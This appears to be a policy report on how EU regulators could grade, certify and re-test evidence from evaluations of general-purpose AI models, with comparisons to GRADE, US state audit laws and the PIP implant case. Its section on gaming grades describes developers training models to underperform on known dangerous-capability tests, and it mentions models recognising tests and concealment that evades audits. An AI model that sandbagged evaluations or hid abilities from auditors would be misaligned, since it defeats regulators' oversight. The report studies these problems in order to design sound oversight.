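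Measure 4.1 requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, improvements in the model's abilities after testing, and safeguards that attackers might bypass. The measure does not expressly require a wider margin when uncertainty is greater, but it would make little sense otherwise, and Appendix 2 asks for a "sufficiently wide" margin. A failed search for an outside evaluator also adds to the uncertainty. Because the Code gives no figures, a developer could set a margin of one percentage point and claim to have complied.

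New information can also reopen an assessment. Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release, for example through user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of known malware for signs of misuse. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its Model Report if something materially undermines its case for release. A better evaluation method or a near miss with a similar model could do this.

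The developer must also list in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its case would fail. The AI Office can treat the evidence as expired once any of these conditions occurs. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. If something else triggers the assessment, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it.

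### A pass mark

A pass mark would tie evidence to regulatory treatment more explicitly. The developer would submit the result of a fixed test for a given risk, and a pass would be sufficient evidence that the risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certification framework of this kind and argues that no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

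Suppose the pass mark is 299 runs without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 1 per cent. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would fail this test 78 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass only 5 per cent of the time, but ten attempts would give its developer a 40 per cent chance of at least one pass. The authority would therefore have to limit retakes, and it would need longer tests that allow a few failures to avoid rejecting good models.

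A pass mark also doesn't work when the test poorly matches the model's use. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts fixed thresholds with guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses the credibility of an AI model for a particular context of use. A GPAI model has too many uses for one number to cover. Pass marks are more promising for narrow claims, such as how often a filter blocks known requests for nerve agent recipes.

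### Graded levels of assurance

The World Health Organization and many other medical guideline writers grade evidence instead of passing or failing it. They use a scale called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs that some results went unpublished, or indirectness, meaning that the studies don't directly address the question at hand. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

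Under GRADE, the trial of biology novices by Hong and colleagues would start at high certainty. It might lose one level for imprecision, because it was small, and another for indirectness if an authority wanted to know about a model from late 2026. It would then be low-certainty evidence about the new model, however well the researchers ran the trial. An AI version of GRADE would also need to lower ratings for signs that the model recognised the test, a problem that doesn't arise with medicines.

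GRADE also rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Doctors can strongly recommend a precaution on weak evidence if the danger is grave enough, and an authority could do the same for AI.

The most developed proposal for AI comes from a group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes it as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It launched on 15 January 2026, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. The same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

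| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What auditors can miss | Feasible (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months; some internal workings, incident records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
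| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Possibly late 2027 |

An assurance level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion. They could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor, so an authority has to read the level and the finding together. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that governments require a specified level when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence, but they do not settle who the law should require to meet which level. The levels suit models that stay on a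 company's servers better than models that anyone can download.

Other proposals address how to combine strong and weak evidence. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it requires. If a developer relied on safeguards but never tested them under attack, excellent benchmark results would not raise the claim's grade. *RAIL* (2026) applies a similar rule in grading the readiness of AI systems on nine levels. It gives no credit for plans, and when the evidence fits two adjacent levels it assigns the lower one. But a high readiness level does not show that a system is safe, since a mature product can still be dangerous.

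Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a matrix for rating both how a team developed a system and how well the system works. They tried it on a document tagging tool and a housing allocation tool, which gives little indication of how well the matrix would work for a frontier model. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has six tiers, but grades companies' frameworks rather than their tests. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) maps kinds of evaluation to provisions of the AI Act and the Code, which could help officials find relevant evidence before grading it.

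These are all still proposals, with no legal effect in the EU. Any graded scheme would also fail if competent graders often graded the same file differently. Brundage and colleagues want funders to support research that measures such agreement between auditors. An authority should probably wait for these measurements before it attaches legal consequences to a grade.

### Lighter scrutiny for stronger evidence

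The Commission already expects to send fewer requests to companies that have signed the Code, but this rewards their choice of method more than the quality of their evidence. Under a graded scheme, a developer with strong evidence would face fewer questions, or fewer requests for access to its model, whether or not it had signed the Code.

EU law offers some support for tying regulatory treatment to the strength of evidence. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that the principle of proportionality requires the regulator to match its actions to their aims. Under the test the article proposes, as summarised in Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, an evaluation must provide meaningful information about the risk, be no more burdensome than any equally effective alternative, and yield information that justifies the cost. If two independent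 teams have already measured a model's hacking ability, a further test might add so little information that the Commission could not justify requiring it. This is a good argument for lighter scrutiny because it needs no new law.

If stronger evidence earns lighter scrutiny, officials may stop checking the files they trust most, where a hidden error would do the most damage. Strong evidence can also show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity calls for close supervision, however good the tests were. Scrutiny must therefore depend on the risk as well as the quality of the evidence, and a recital of the Code already ties scrutiny to risk.

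### Shifting the burden of proof

A harmonised standard would shift the burden of proof to the authority. A graded scheme could do the same for any file above a certain grade, so that the AI Office would have to show what was wrong with it. Measure 8.1 of the Code contains a limited presumption of this kind, under which a company that follows a listed structure is presumed to have allocated responsibility for risk properly. The Code has no similar presumption for evaluations. The AI Office probably could not create one by issuing a grading scale, because the AI Act reserves the presumption of conformity for standards and common specifications.

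The developer would gain legal certainty, but it would also hold most of the information the AI Office would need to rebut the presumption. For example, an official who suspected a flaw in a test might need logs that only the developer had.

The burden of proof can also shift against a developer that withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without adequate justification. For example, if a company withheld the version of its model that does not refuse requests, the auditors could assume that the refusals hide a dangerous ability. The AI Office could reason similarly when judging whether a safety margin is wide enough.

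### Protection from liability

Some proposals would shield developers from certain lawsuits if they submit to audits, as California's SB 813 was meant to do. This could benefit a developer more than fewer inquiries from EU regulators would. But if an audit missed something, the people harmed by the model would bear the loss, and the developer would have less reason to look for problems the auditors missed.

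Brundage and colleagues think protection from liability is most justified when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that best practice could not have prevented. They warn that giving developers broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. The AI Office could not grant such protection, because injured people sue under laws other than the AI Act.

They also suggest a "safe harbor" to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Without it, an auditor that earns $500,000 from an audit might refuse to examine the riskiest models, because it could face a far larger claim if the company's share price fell after a critical report. The safe harbor would have to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

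### One model and three files of evidence

Suppose a company that has signed the Code wants to release Heron, a hypothetical model. Its framework requires stronger safeguards if the model can solve 50 per cent of a range of difficult hacking tasks. The company could submit one of these files:

- **Internal benchmarks only.** The company's own staff test the version without refusals, which solves 25 of 100 tasks.
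- **External tests with limited access.** The file contains the same internal result. An outside team also tests the public version for ten business days and sees it solve 15 of 100 tasks.
- **Embedded evaluation with replication.** Six outsiders work inside the company for four months and choose their own tasks. The version without refusals solves 121 of 400, and a second team repeats the test with a similar result.

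The company includes a safety margin by adding allowances to the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the version without refusals. The Code prescribes no allowances, so these are invented.

| | Internal only | External, limited access | Embedded, replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Upper end of interval | 34% | 34% | 35% |
| Allowance for weak elicitation | 10 points | 10 points | 5 points |
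| Allowance for missing or limited outside checks | 10 points | 5 points | none |
| Allowance for gains in ability after the test | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Total | 59% | 54% | 45% |

The embedded team reports the highest score, yet only its file keeps Heron below the threshold, because the larger test has a narrower interval and the outsiders' work justifies smaller allowances. A company that took its safety margin seriously would therefore already have a reason to pay for better evidence, but one that chose tiny allowances would not.

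The Code and a graded scheme would treat the files differently:

| File | What the Code implies | What a graded scheme could add |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The company breaks its commitment unless Heron is similarly safe to a reference model or the search for evaluators failed | No assurance level; the AI Office asks for an outside test first |
| External, limited access | The company has used outsiders, but the AI Office can dispute whether their access and time were adequate | Probably below AAL-1; credit only for a narrow claim about what ordinary customers can do |
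| Embedded, replicated | The company meets the requirement for outside testing if the evaluators are qualified and independent | Probably AAL-2; the AI Office does not repeat the test unless a random check selects it |

The external team's file does not meet AAL-1 because auditors at that level can test several versions and switch off the safety filters. The embedded team's work does not meet AAL-3, which takes years and requires someone other than the company to pay.

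The largest gap in the Code is that Heron can become the reference model for its successor even if the internal file is the only evidence. The company need only add enough safeguards to find the risk acceptable and submit its Model Report. A revised Code could allow only models with independent, well-graded evidence to serve as references. This modest change would stop companies from carrying weak evidence over from one model to the next.

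### How developers could game a grade

The more a grade affects regulatory treatment, the more a developer gains by influencing it. Measure 7.3 requires developers to report all relevant results, but they still choose many of the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing and registering an evaluation's questions, metrics and success criteria before anyone sees the results. If the AI Office held the register, it could ask why a registered test was missing from the Model Report.

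Registration should not prevent unplanned testing, because red teams often find weaknesses by following unexpected leads, and the Code requires some open-ended tests. A sensible rule would be to accept evidence of danger from any test but evidence of safety mainly from registered tests.

Developers can also "teach to the test" by training their models on similar data, even if the questions never leak, as Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. A developer would want a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, so it might train the model to fail the known tasks while leaving the general ability intact. Private tasks would expose this too, because the model would score higher on them than on the known tasks. If Heron solved 25 of 100 known tasks but 40 of 100 equally difficult new ones, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.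 The evaluators would have to replace the private tasks regularly.

Stopping a test early can also distort the result. If a developer checks its data after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as it sees a statistically significant result at the 5 per cent level, its chance of a false positive rises to about 14 per cent. The developer should fix the number of runs in advance or use a stopping rule that corrects for repeated checks. It should also set a rule for when to stop elicitation, for example when several more days of work by testers have not raised the score.

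### Costs for small developers

A $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost a company with $20 million in annual revenue 3 per cent of that revenue, but would cost a company with $20 billion only 0.003 per cent. If a good grade brought lighter supervision, large companies could afford it far more easily.

The problem is smaller than these figures suggest for models above the compute threshold, because training one probably costs tens of millions of dollars. It would be more serious for a company if the Commission designated its cheaper model as having systemic risk. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies shorten their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for support with external evaluation. It also encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardised evaluations could reduce costs across borders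 and lower barriers for new companies.

Subsidised audits or free access to private test sets would help small companies without making evidence grades misleading. Giving these companies better grades for the same evidence would be a mistake, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue.

### Expiry dates and random re-testing

A grade can remain in force after the model it describes has changed. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate names the model version, safety settings and form of release it depends on, and loses its level if any of these changes materially. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require a new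 audit.

Heron's safety margin includes five points that the company allowed for weak elicitation, which suggests that the grade should lapse if someone publishes a method that raises the scores of comparable models by more than that. The grade should also lapse if the company gives Heron powerful new tools, and in any case after six months, the Code's normal interval for updating reports. The evaluators would also have to check that customers are using the version they tested. At AAL-2, auditors would do this by comparing statistical signatures of the tested and deployed versions.

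Random re-testing would discourage developers from gaming the scheme and catch honest mistakes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a separate auditor with equivalent access could repeat an audit to check its quality. Suppose the AI Office arranged re-tests of one release in five, chosen at random, and each re-test found 80 per cent of serious errors. A developer that hid such an error in each of four releases a year would have about a 50 per cent chance of being caught that year. Files with the best grades would have to remain eligible for re-testing, since officials would otherwise examine them least.

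The extra staffing looks manageable. If external testing under the Code takes about 15 full-time teams, re-testing a fifth of the releases would take about three more.

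## Who could certify evaluators and their findings

Grades, expiry dates and random re-tests only work if someone has the authority to apply them, and the EU has not settled who has that authority for GPAI models. The problem predates the Code. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that at a workshop in October 2024, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad pointed to the lack of clear frameworks for telling which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and in which areas.

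### Three separate jobs

"Certifying an evaluation" can mean approving the organisation that ran it, confirming that the test was sound, or accepting the risk that remains. The EU currently divides these jobs as follows:

| Job | For GPAI models | For high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evaluator competent and independent? | The developer chooses and gives reasons; the AI Office can question the choice | A national authority designates notified bodies |
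| Is this evaluation sound? | The AI Office can dispute it or test the model itself | The provider decides, or a notified body where the Act requires one |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The developer decides before release; the Commission can intervene | The provider or notified body applies the Act's requirements; market surveillance authorities can intervene |

A good answer to one question does not settle the others. Expert virologists may have tested the wrong version of a model, and a well-run test may show that the model poses a serious danger.

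Approved evaluators would also produce many flawed tests. If they got nine out of ten tests right, which is only a guess, about 16 of the estimated 160 external tests a year would be flawed, and someone would have to find them.

For GPAI models, nobody has clear authority to approve an evaluator or confirm that a test is sound. A developer that hears nothing after sending its Model Report cannot tell whether officials found its tests convincing or have not read the report. The law is clearer about the remaining risk. The Commission can order a developer to reduce it, but does not approve models in advance.

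### The AI Office

The AI Office is the obvious candidate because it already receives the Model Reports and enforces the duties behind them. Soder and Oueslati (2025) want the Office to accredit evaluators. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, the interface position statement that called for compulsory external testing, they argue that a clear scheme would ensure competence and independence, and that developers would share secrets more readily with organisations they could trust. They also call for competitions, grants and other public funding, since a scheme is of little use if few organisations can apply.

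The Office's scoring of evaluators' qualifications and independence is a step in this direction. The European Commission's call for the January workshop gives the Office as an example of who could grade embedded evaluators. But the Act does not empower the Office to license evaluators of GPAI models. A revised Code could commit signatories to hire only evaluators above a certain score. A licensing requirement that also bound other companies would probably need an amendment to the Act.

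Staffing is a smaller problem than it first seems. If 40 organisations applied and each application took 30 working days, the Office would need about six people for a year, though that is still roughly one in six of the 38 people it had working on AI safety in July. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported just before enforcement began that 38 more people would join the Office, but these may be the posts that still depend on the 2027 budget.

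The Office does not depend on developers for money, but it is part of the Commission, which also wants Europe to catch up with the United States and China in AI. A more serious objection is that officials who had accredited an evaluator would have to admit a mistake if they later rejected its work. Evaluators who needed the Office's approval might also hesitate to publish findings that contradicted the Office. Separate teams for accreditation and enforcement would reduce the problem, but both would still report to the same management.

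### The Scientific Panel and the taskforce proposal

The Scientific Panel could make certification somewhat more independent of the Office. The Brussels Times reports that the panel's 60 members serve two-year terms and include specialists in frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity, and the Act requires them to be independent of AI providers.

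The panel's legal tasks are mainly advisory. Under Article 68(3), it alerts the AI Office to possible systemic risks, helps develop tools and methods for evaluating models, advises on classification and supports market surveillance authorities on request. The article does not mention approving evaluators, but it introduces the tasks on GPAI models with the words "in particular", which suggests that the list is not exhaustive. The panel could therefore probably advise the Office on an evaluator's competence, but the wording is a weak basis for giving evaluators binding licences.

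The panel has only just begun its work. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control. On 23 November it met in person for the first time and was still working out the scope of its initial work on evaluations. Even if it had the mandate, its 60 experts, who are not Office staff, could not inspect every laboratory and read every test log. They would be more useful for resolving disputes over methods.

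A proposal from before the Code would have given these jobs to a dedicated body. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper, suggest a group of independent researchers with three main duties:

- keep a list of systemic risks up to date and describe experiments that would demonstrate each one;
- publish standards for evaluations and revise them regularly, for example every year;
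- vet and approve outside evaluators, review their fitness periodically, and audit the methods and results of evaluations.

The audits would cover evaluations by developers, outside evaluators and the AI Office, both before and after release. Auditing the Office's own evaluations is valuable because the Office can also run a bad test, and a developer facing an order based on that test would want someone outside the Office to check it.

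The taskforce could sit within the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the member states. Only the forum's rules would admit people from industry. The researchers would also allow staff of third-party auditing firms to be members, which is risky because the taskforce would approve such firms. A member could vote on a competitor's application, or be reluctant to set a standard that their own employer would fail.

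Paskov and colleagues cite the EU's 2022 code on disinformation as a precedent. In that code, companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft committed to developing, funding and cooperating with an independent body that vets researchers who want access to data. A voluntary code can therefore help to create a vetting body without new legislation. The 2025 Code did not create the proposed taskforce. Its Signatory Taskforce is a forum, chaired by the AI Office, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code.

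The researchers acknowledge that the taskforce might be unable to match industry salaries, or that its rules on consensus and conflicts of interest might make it too slow. They also warn that extra paperwork could deter new evaluators when there are already too few, and that standards could create a false sense of security. They suggest alternatives such as shared testing infrastructure and rewards for people who find flaws, which would produce more evidence without anyone having to decide who is qualified.

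### Accreditation bodies and notified bodies

Each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, under a 2008 regulation on accreditation and market surveillance. These bodies may not make a profit or compete with the organisations they assess. They usually judge test laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that covers staff, equipment, methods and records. Authorities throughout the EU must accept the accreditations of bodies that have passed a review by their peers, so an evaluator accredited in Portugal would not need to apply again in Poland.

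Accreditation bodies have decades of experience in judging whether a laboratory is competent separately from whether the product it tests is safe. Their approach would suit fixed benchmarks. An assessor could watch the evaluator run a known test, inspect its logs and give it a reference model that other laboratories had already scored. If five competent laboratories scored the model between 58 and 62 per cent, an applicant that reported 75 per cent would have to explain the difference.

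The approach would work less well for red-teaming, where a good team invents new attacks during the test. An accreditation covers named activities, so approval to run a virology benchmark would not show that an evaluator can break safeguards. Accreditation bodies also need agreed methods to assess against, and few exist for evaluating GPAI models. Assessors who know how to check a chemistry laboratory may not notice that an evaluator has elicited a model's capabilities poorly.

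Notified bodies can certify certain high-risk systems, but they have no mandate to certify GPAI models or their evaluators. Some could become evaluators, since they know how to examine technical files and handle confidential information. They would then need someone else's approval, and the provider whose product they assess would still be paying them.

### Standards organisations

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, could write the requirements that an accreditation body needs, but they do not check whether anyone meets them. CEN has a permanent seat in the Advisory Forum and a technical cooperation agreement with ISO, its international counterpart, so European work on evaluation could feed into a global standard. ISO and its sister organisation IEC have already published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. However, a good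 auditor of management systems may not be able to test a model for hacking ability.

The AI Evaluator Forum has moved faster with its AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators on independence, depth of access and transparency. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) recommends that the Commission endorse minimum conditions based on AEF-1 and begin to define a light accreditation procedure that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

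Speed matters because the official standards for high-risk systems are already late, and a method for testing AI agents may be obsolete before a committee votes on it. Official committees are more open to the public bodies and companies affected by the standards, although companies can afford to send more people than campaign groups. A practical compromise would be to put lasting requirements, such as independence and record-keeping, in an official standard and leave the choice of tests to a body that can revise its choices every few months.

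### Public institutes and Hungary's safety teams

Public AI institutes such as Britain's AISI employ people who test frontier models, and they do not depend on fees from developers. But those that rely on developers' agreement for access cannot vouch for a model that its developer declines to share. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, days before the company's chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators.

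A foreign institute's approval also has no special legal status in the EU, and a government that hosts a leading developer may not want its institute to embarrass the company. Soder and Oueslati therefore suggest that the AI Office and member states build or expand public testing capacity, and cite France's national institute for AI security as a model. In a letter to other EU governments, Finland and Estonia similarly called for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which cites Politico.

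Hungary's discussion paper of October 2026 proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who would work inside AI companies while models are still being developed and tested. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), which includes an interview with Hungary's technology minister, the experts could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous. Calea Europeană adds that Hungary wants the evaluators to be vetted and security-cleared before an incident happens.

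The minister argues that developers' voluntary promises are not enough and that the EU would be more effective than countries acting separately. His first point is persuasive, because a team with a legal right to stay would have less reason than an invited team to please its host.

However, FAST would need much more than a list of qualified people. A power to halt development would probably require new legislation, because the Act exempts research and development. Most frontier developers are based outside the EU. The EU could make access for FAST a condition of selling in Europe, but a company could keep its model off the European market and continue developing it.

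Another difficulty, raised by Martino Lena, is that extra experts "still grade against standards set by providers". A FAST member might see every test and still have no agreed basis for saying that a 45 per cent success rate on hacking tasks is too high. If the same team ran the tests and ordered the halt, it would be doing two of the three jobs, and nobody would check its work before a company lost months of development. FAST could order an urgent halt itself if another body had to confirm it within, say, two weeks.

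### Private auditors and evaluators' associations

Private evaluators have much of the practical expertise, so an association of them could assess applicants more knowledgeably than most public bodies. It could ask members to review each other's tests, and it could expel those who broke its rules. The Act gives such an association no mandate, but the AI Office could treat membership as evidence of competence. Members would have conflicts of interest, however, because they would be judging their competitors and, in a small field, their friends.

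Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, who approved accounts that later proved false. Soder and Oueslati cite the two scandals to show why companies should not check themselves, but the scandals are better evidence for supervising auditors than for merely requiring them. American accountants largely policed their own profession until Enron collapsed and Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register and inspect audit firms. Paskov and colleagues use a proposal modelled on the PCAOB for their taskforce's rules on evaluators' conduct.

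### What California and Illinois enacted

Two American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. California's law governs who may act as an auditor but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois's law requires large developers to hire an auditor of their choice.

| | California, SB 813 | California, AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | State designation for expert auditors | Compulsory registration for auditors | Annual audit for large frontier developers |
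| Who approves the auditor | Government Operations Agency | The same agency registers auditors and can remove them | The developer chooses one that meets conditions in the law |
| Key date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Legal benefit of a good audit | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit, but not conclusive | None in the official summary | No immunity under the audit provisions |

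Under California's SB 813, an auditor can apply for designation as an independent verification organisation. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for competence and independence, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Possible grounds for doing so include conflicts of interest, poor records and misleading audit reports. Developers do not need a designated auditor to develop or release a model in California.

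SB 813's independence criteria closely resemble the Code's, except that SB 813 allows financial dependence if the conflict is managed. Auditors may charge market rates as long as payment does not depend on the result. An auditor that earned 80 per cent of its income from one developer might therefore qualify in California but fail the Code's definition.

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version of SB 813 with a legal presumption that could have protected developers of certified models in civil cases. The law as enacted provides only that an audit performed to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the audit to a jury, but the injured person can still argue that the auditor missed something. This is sensible while nobody knows how reliable the audits will be.

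AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors but appears to require less of them. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must give the agency specified information, pay a fee and follow rules on independence. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it or retaliate against whistleblowers. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The summary includes no mention of a competence examination, so a registration number does not appear to be evidence of an auditor's quality.

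Citizen Portal reports that the main objection at a hearing on an earlier draft came from the California Chamber of Commerce. It called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without such standards would create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, without which businesses could not work. The timetable partly addresses the Chamber's objection, since the criteria under SB 813 are due a year before registration becomes compulsory. But those criteria apply only to auditors who seek the optional designation, which registration does not require.

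MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees the California laws as groundwork for later requirements.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

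The developer must choose an auditor with proven competence and experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The audit provisions do not require the state to approve the auditor, so a poor choice might become apparent only after the report appears.

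The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 of the law, which includes a duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls and explains any material departures from the law. It does not have to decide whether the models are acceptably safe, so a company with a lax framework could get a good report for following it closely.

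The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and can limit its note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must name the people who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest, which gives outsiders some way to judge the auditor even if it has no licence.

The audit brings no immunity under Section 10, but a clean report might help a company defend a false statement about safety, which the law excuses if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since even a light technical audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, the first penalty is not a strong deterrent against skipping the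 audit.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine.

### What a certificate guaranteed in the PIP case

Europe has already had to decide what a certifier owes the public. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants with a CE mark, and the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and did not inspect its business records or order tests of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet the required quality.

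TÜV's certificate meant that the quality system and design file PIP presented met the rules. It did not guarantee that PIP followed that file in the factory, or that anyone had tested the gel in a particular implant. Patients who saw the CE mark could hardly have known this.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what EU law required of TÜV. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the EU court held that:

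- a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records;
- if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations;
- the notified body's role was to protect the people who would receive the devices, but national law determined when a culpable failure made it liable to them.

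National law had to respect the EU principles of equivalence and effectiveness, which prevent a country from treating claims based on EU law worse than similar domestic claims or making them practically impossible to win. The ruling therefore left open whether TÜV was liable. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in France the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent in its work on the same product.

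The court interpreted the old medical device directive, so its judgment does not automatically determine a notified body's duties under the AI Act. The EU has since required unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits of a provider's quality system and lets the notified body run further tests during them, but it does not expressly require unannounced audits. Article 31 generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance.

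The liability of GPAI model evaluators is even less certain, because the Act gives them no certifying role. A developer could sue an evaluator for breach of contract. National law would determine whether a person harmed by the model could sue, and an evaluator that had promised only to run one benchmark would have a good defence.

The closest AI equivalent of PIP's fraud would be a developer giving evaluators one version of a model and customers another. An unannounced comparison of the tested and deployed versions could reveal the switch, which a certificate based on the developer's documents would not. The second holding also suggests that AI evaluators who see signs of a problem, such as missing logs or a sudden change in the model's behaviour, should have to investigate or withdraw their approval, even if their normal checks are light.

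### Accepting tests from other countries

A regulator can safely rely on a foreign test only if it knows that the evaluators were competent, that the report describes the test in enough detail, and that the tested model is the one on sale in its market. It also needs legal permission to use the report and to see the confidential parts.

Chemical safety has a system that meets most of these conditions. Under a 1981 decision by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, members accept each other's safety data if the laboratory used agreed test methods and followed good laboratory practice, a set of rules on planning, recording and archiving studies. Government inspectors check the laboratories. Countries therefore share the first two jobs, but each still judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable and whether to permit the chemical. This would be a good division for AI too.

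Evaluations of GPAI models do not yet have agreed methods or inspectors of that kind. Christoph proposes starting with a common reporting format. Each Model Report would contain a standard summary of the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation, the statistics and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use this summary to decide whether the evaluation met local requirements, without ordering a new evaluation. He does not want everyone to use the same tests, because different methods can reveal different risks.

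If five jurisdictions each demanded their own version of the 160 tests a year, evaluators would need about 75 full-time teams instead of 15. Christoph acknowledges that countries with their own AI industries may prefer to pay for separate schemes because these help build local expertise.

Several kinds of agreement already exist, but none of them was written for evaluations of GPAI models:

| Arrangement | What it lets authorities accept | Limit for GPAI models |
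|---|---|---|
| EU mutual recognition agreements, for example with the United States, Japan and Australia | Conformity assessments of listed products, such as telecommunications equipment | They cover only the listed products |
| Article 39 of the AI Act | Work by foreign bodies acting as notified bodies, if the EU has an agreement with their country | It concerns high-risk systems |
| The ILAC arrangement between accreditation bodies | Accreditations of laboratories in other countries | It needs an accredited test to recognise |
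| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Shared methods and guidance | It does not oblige a regulator to accept a result |

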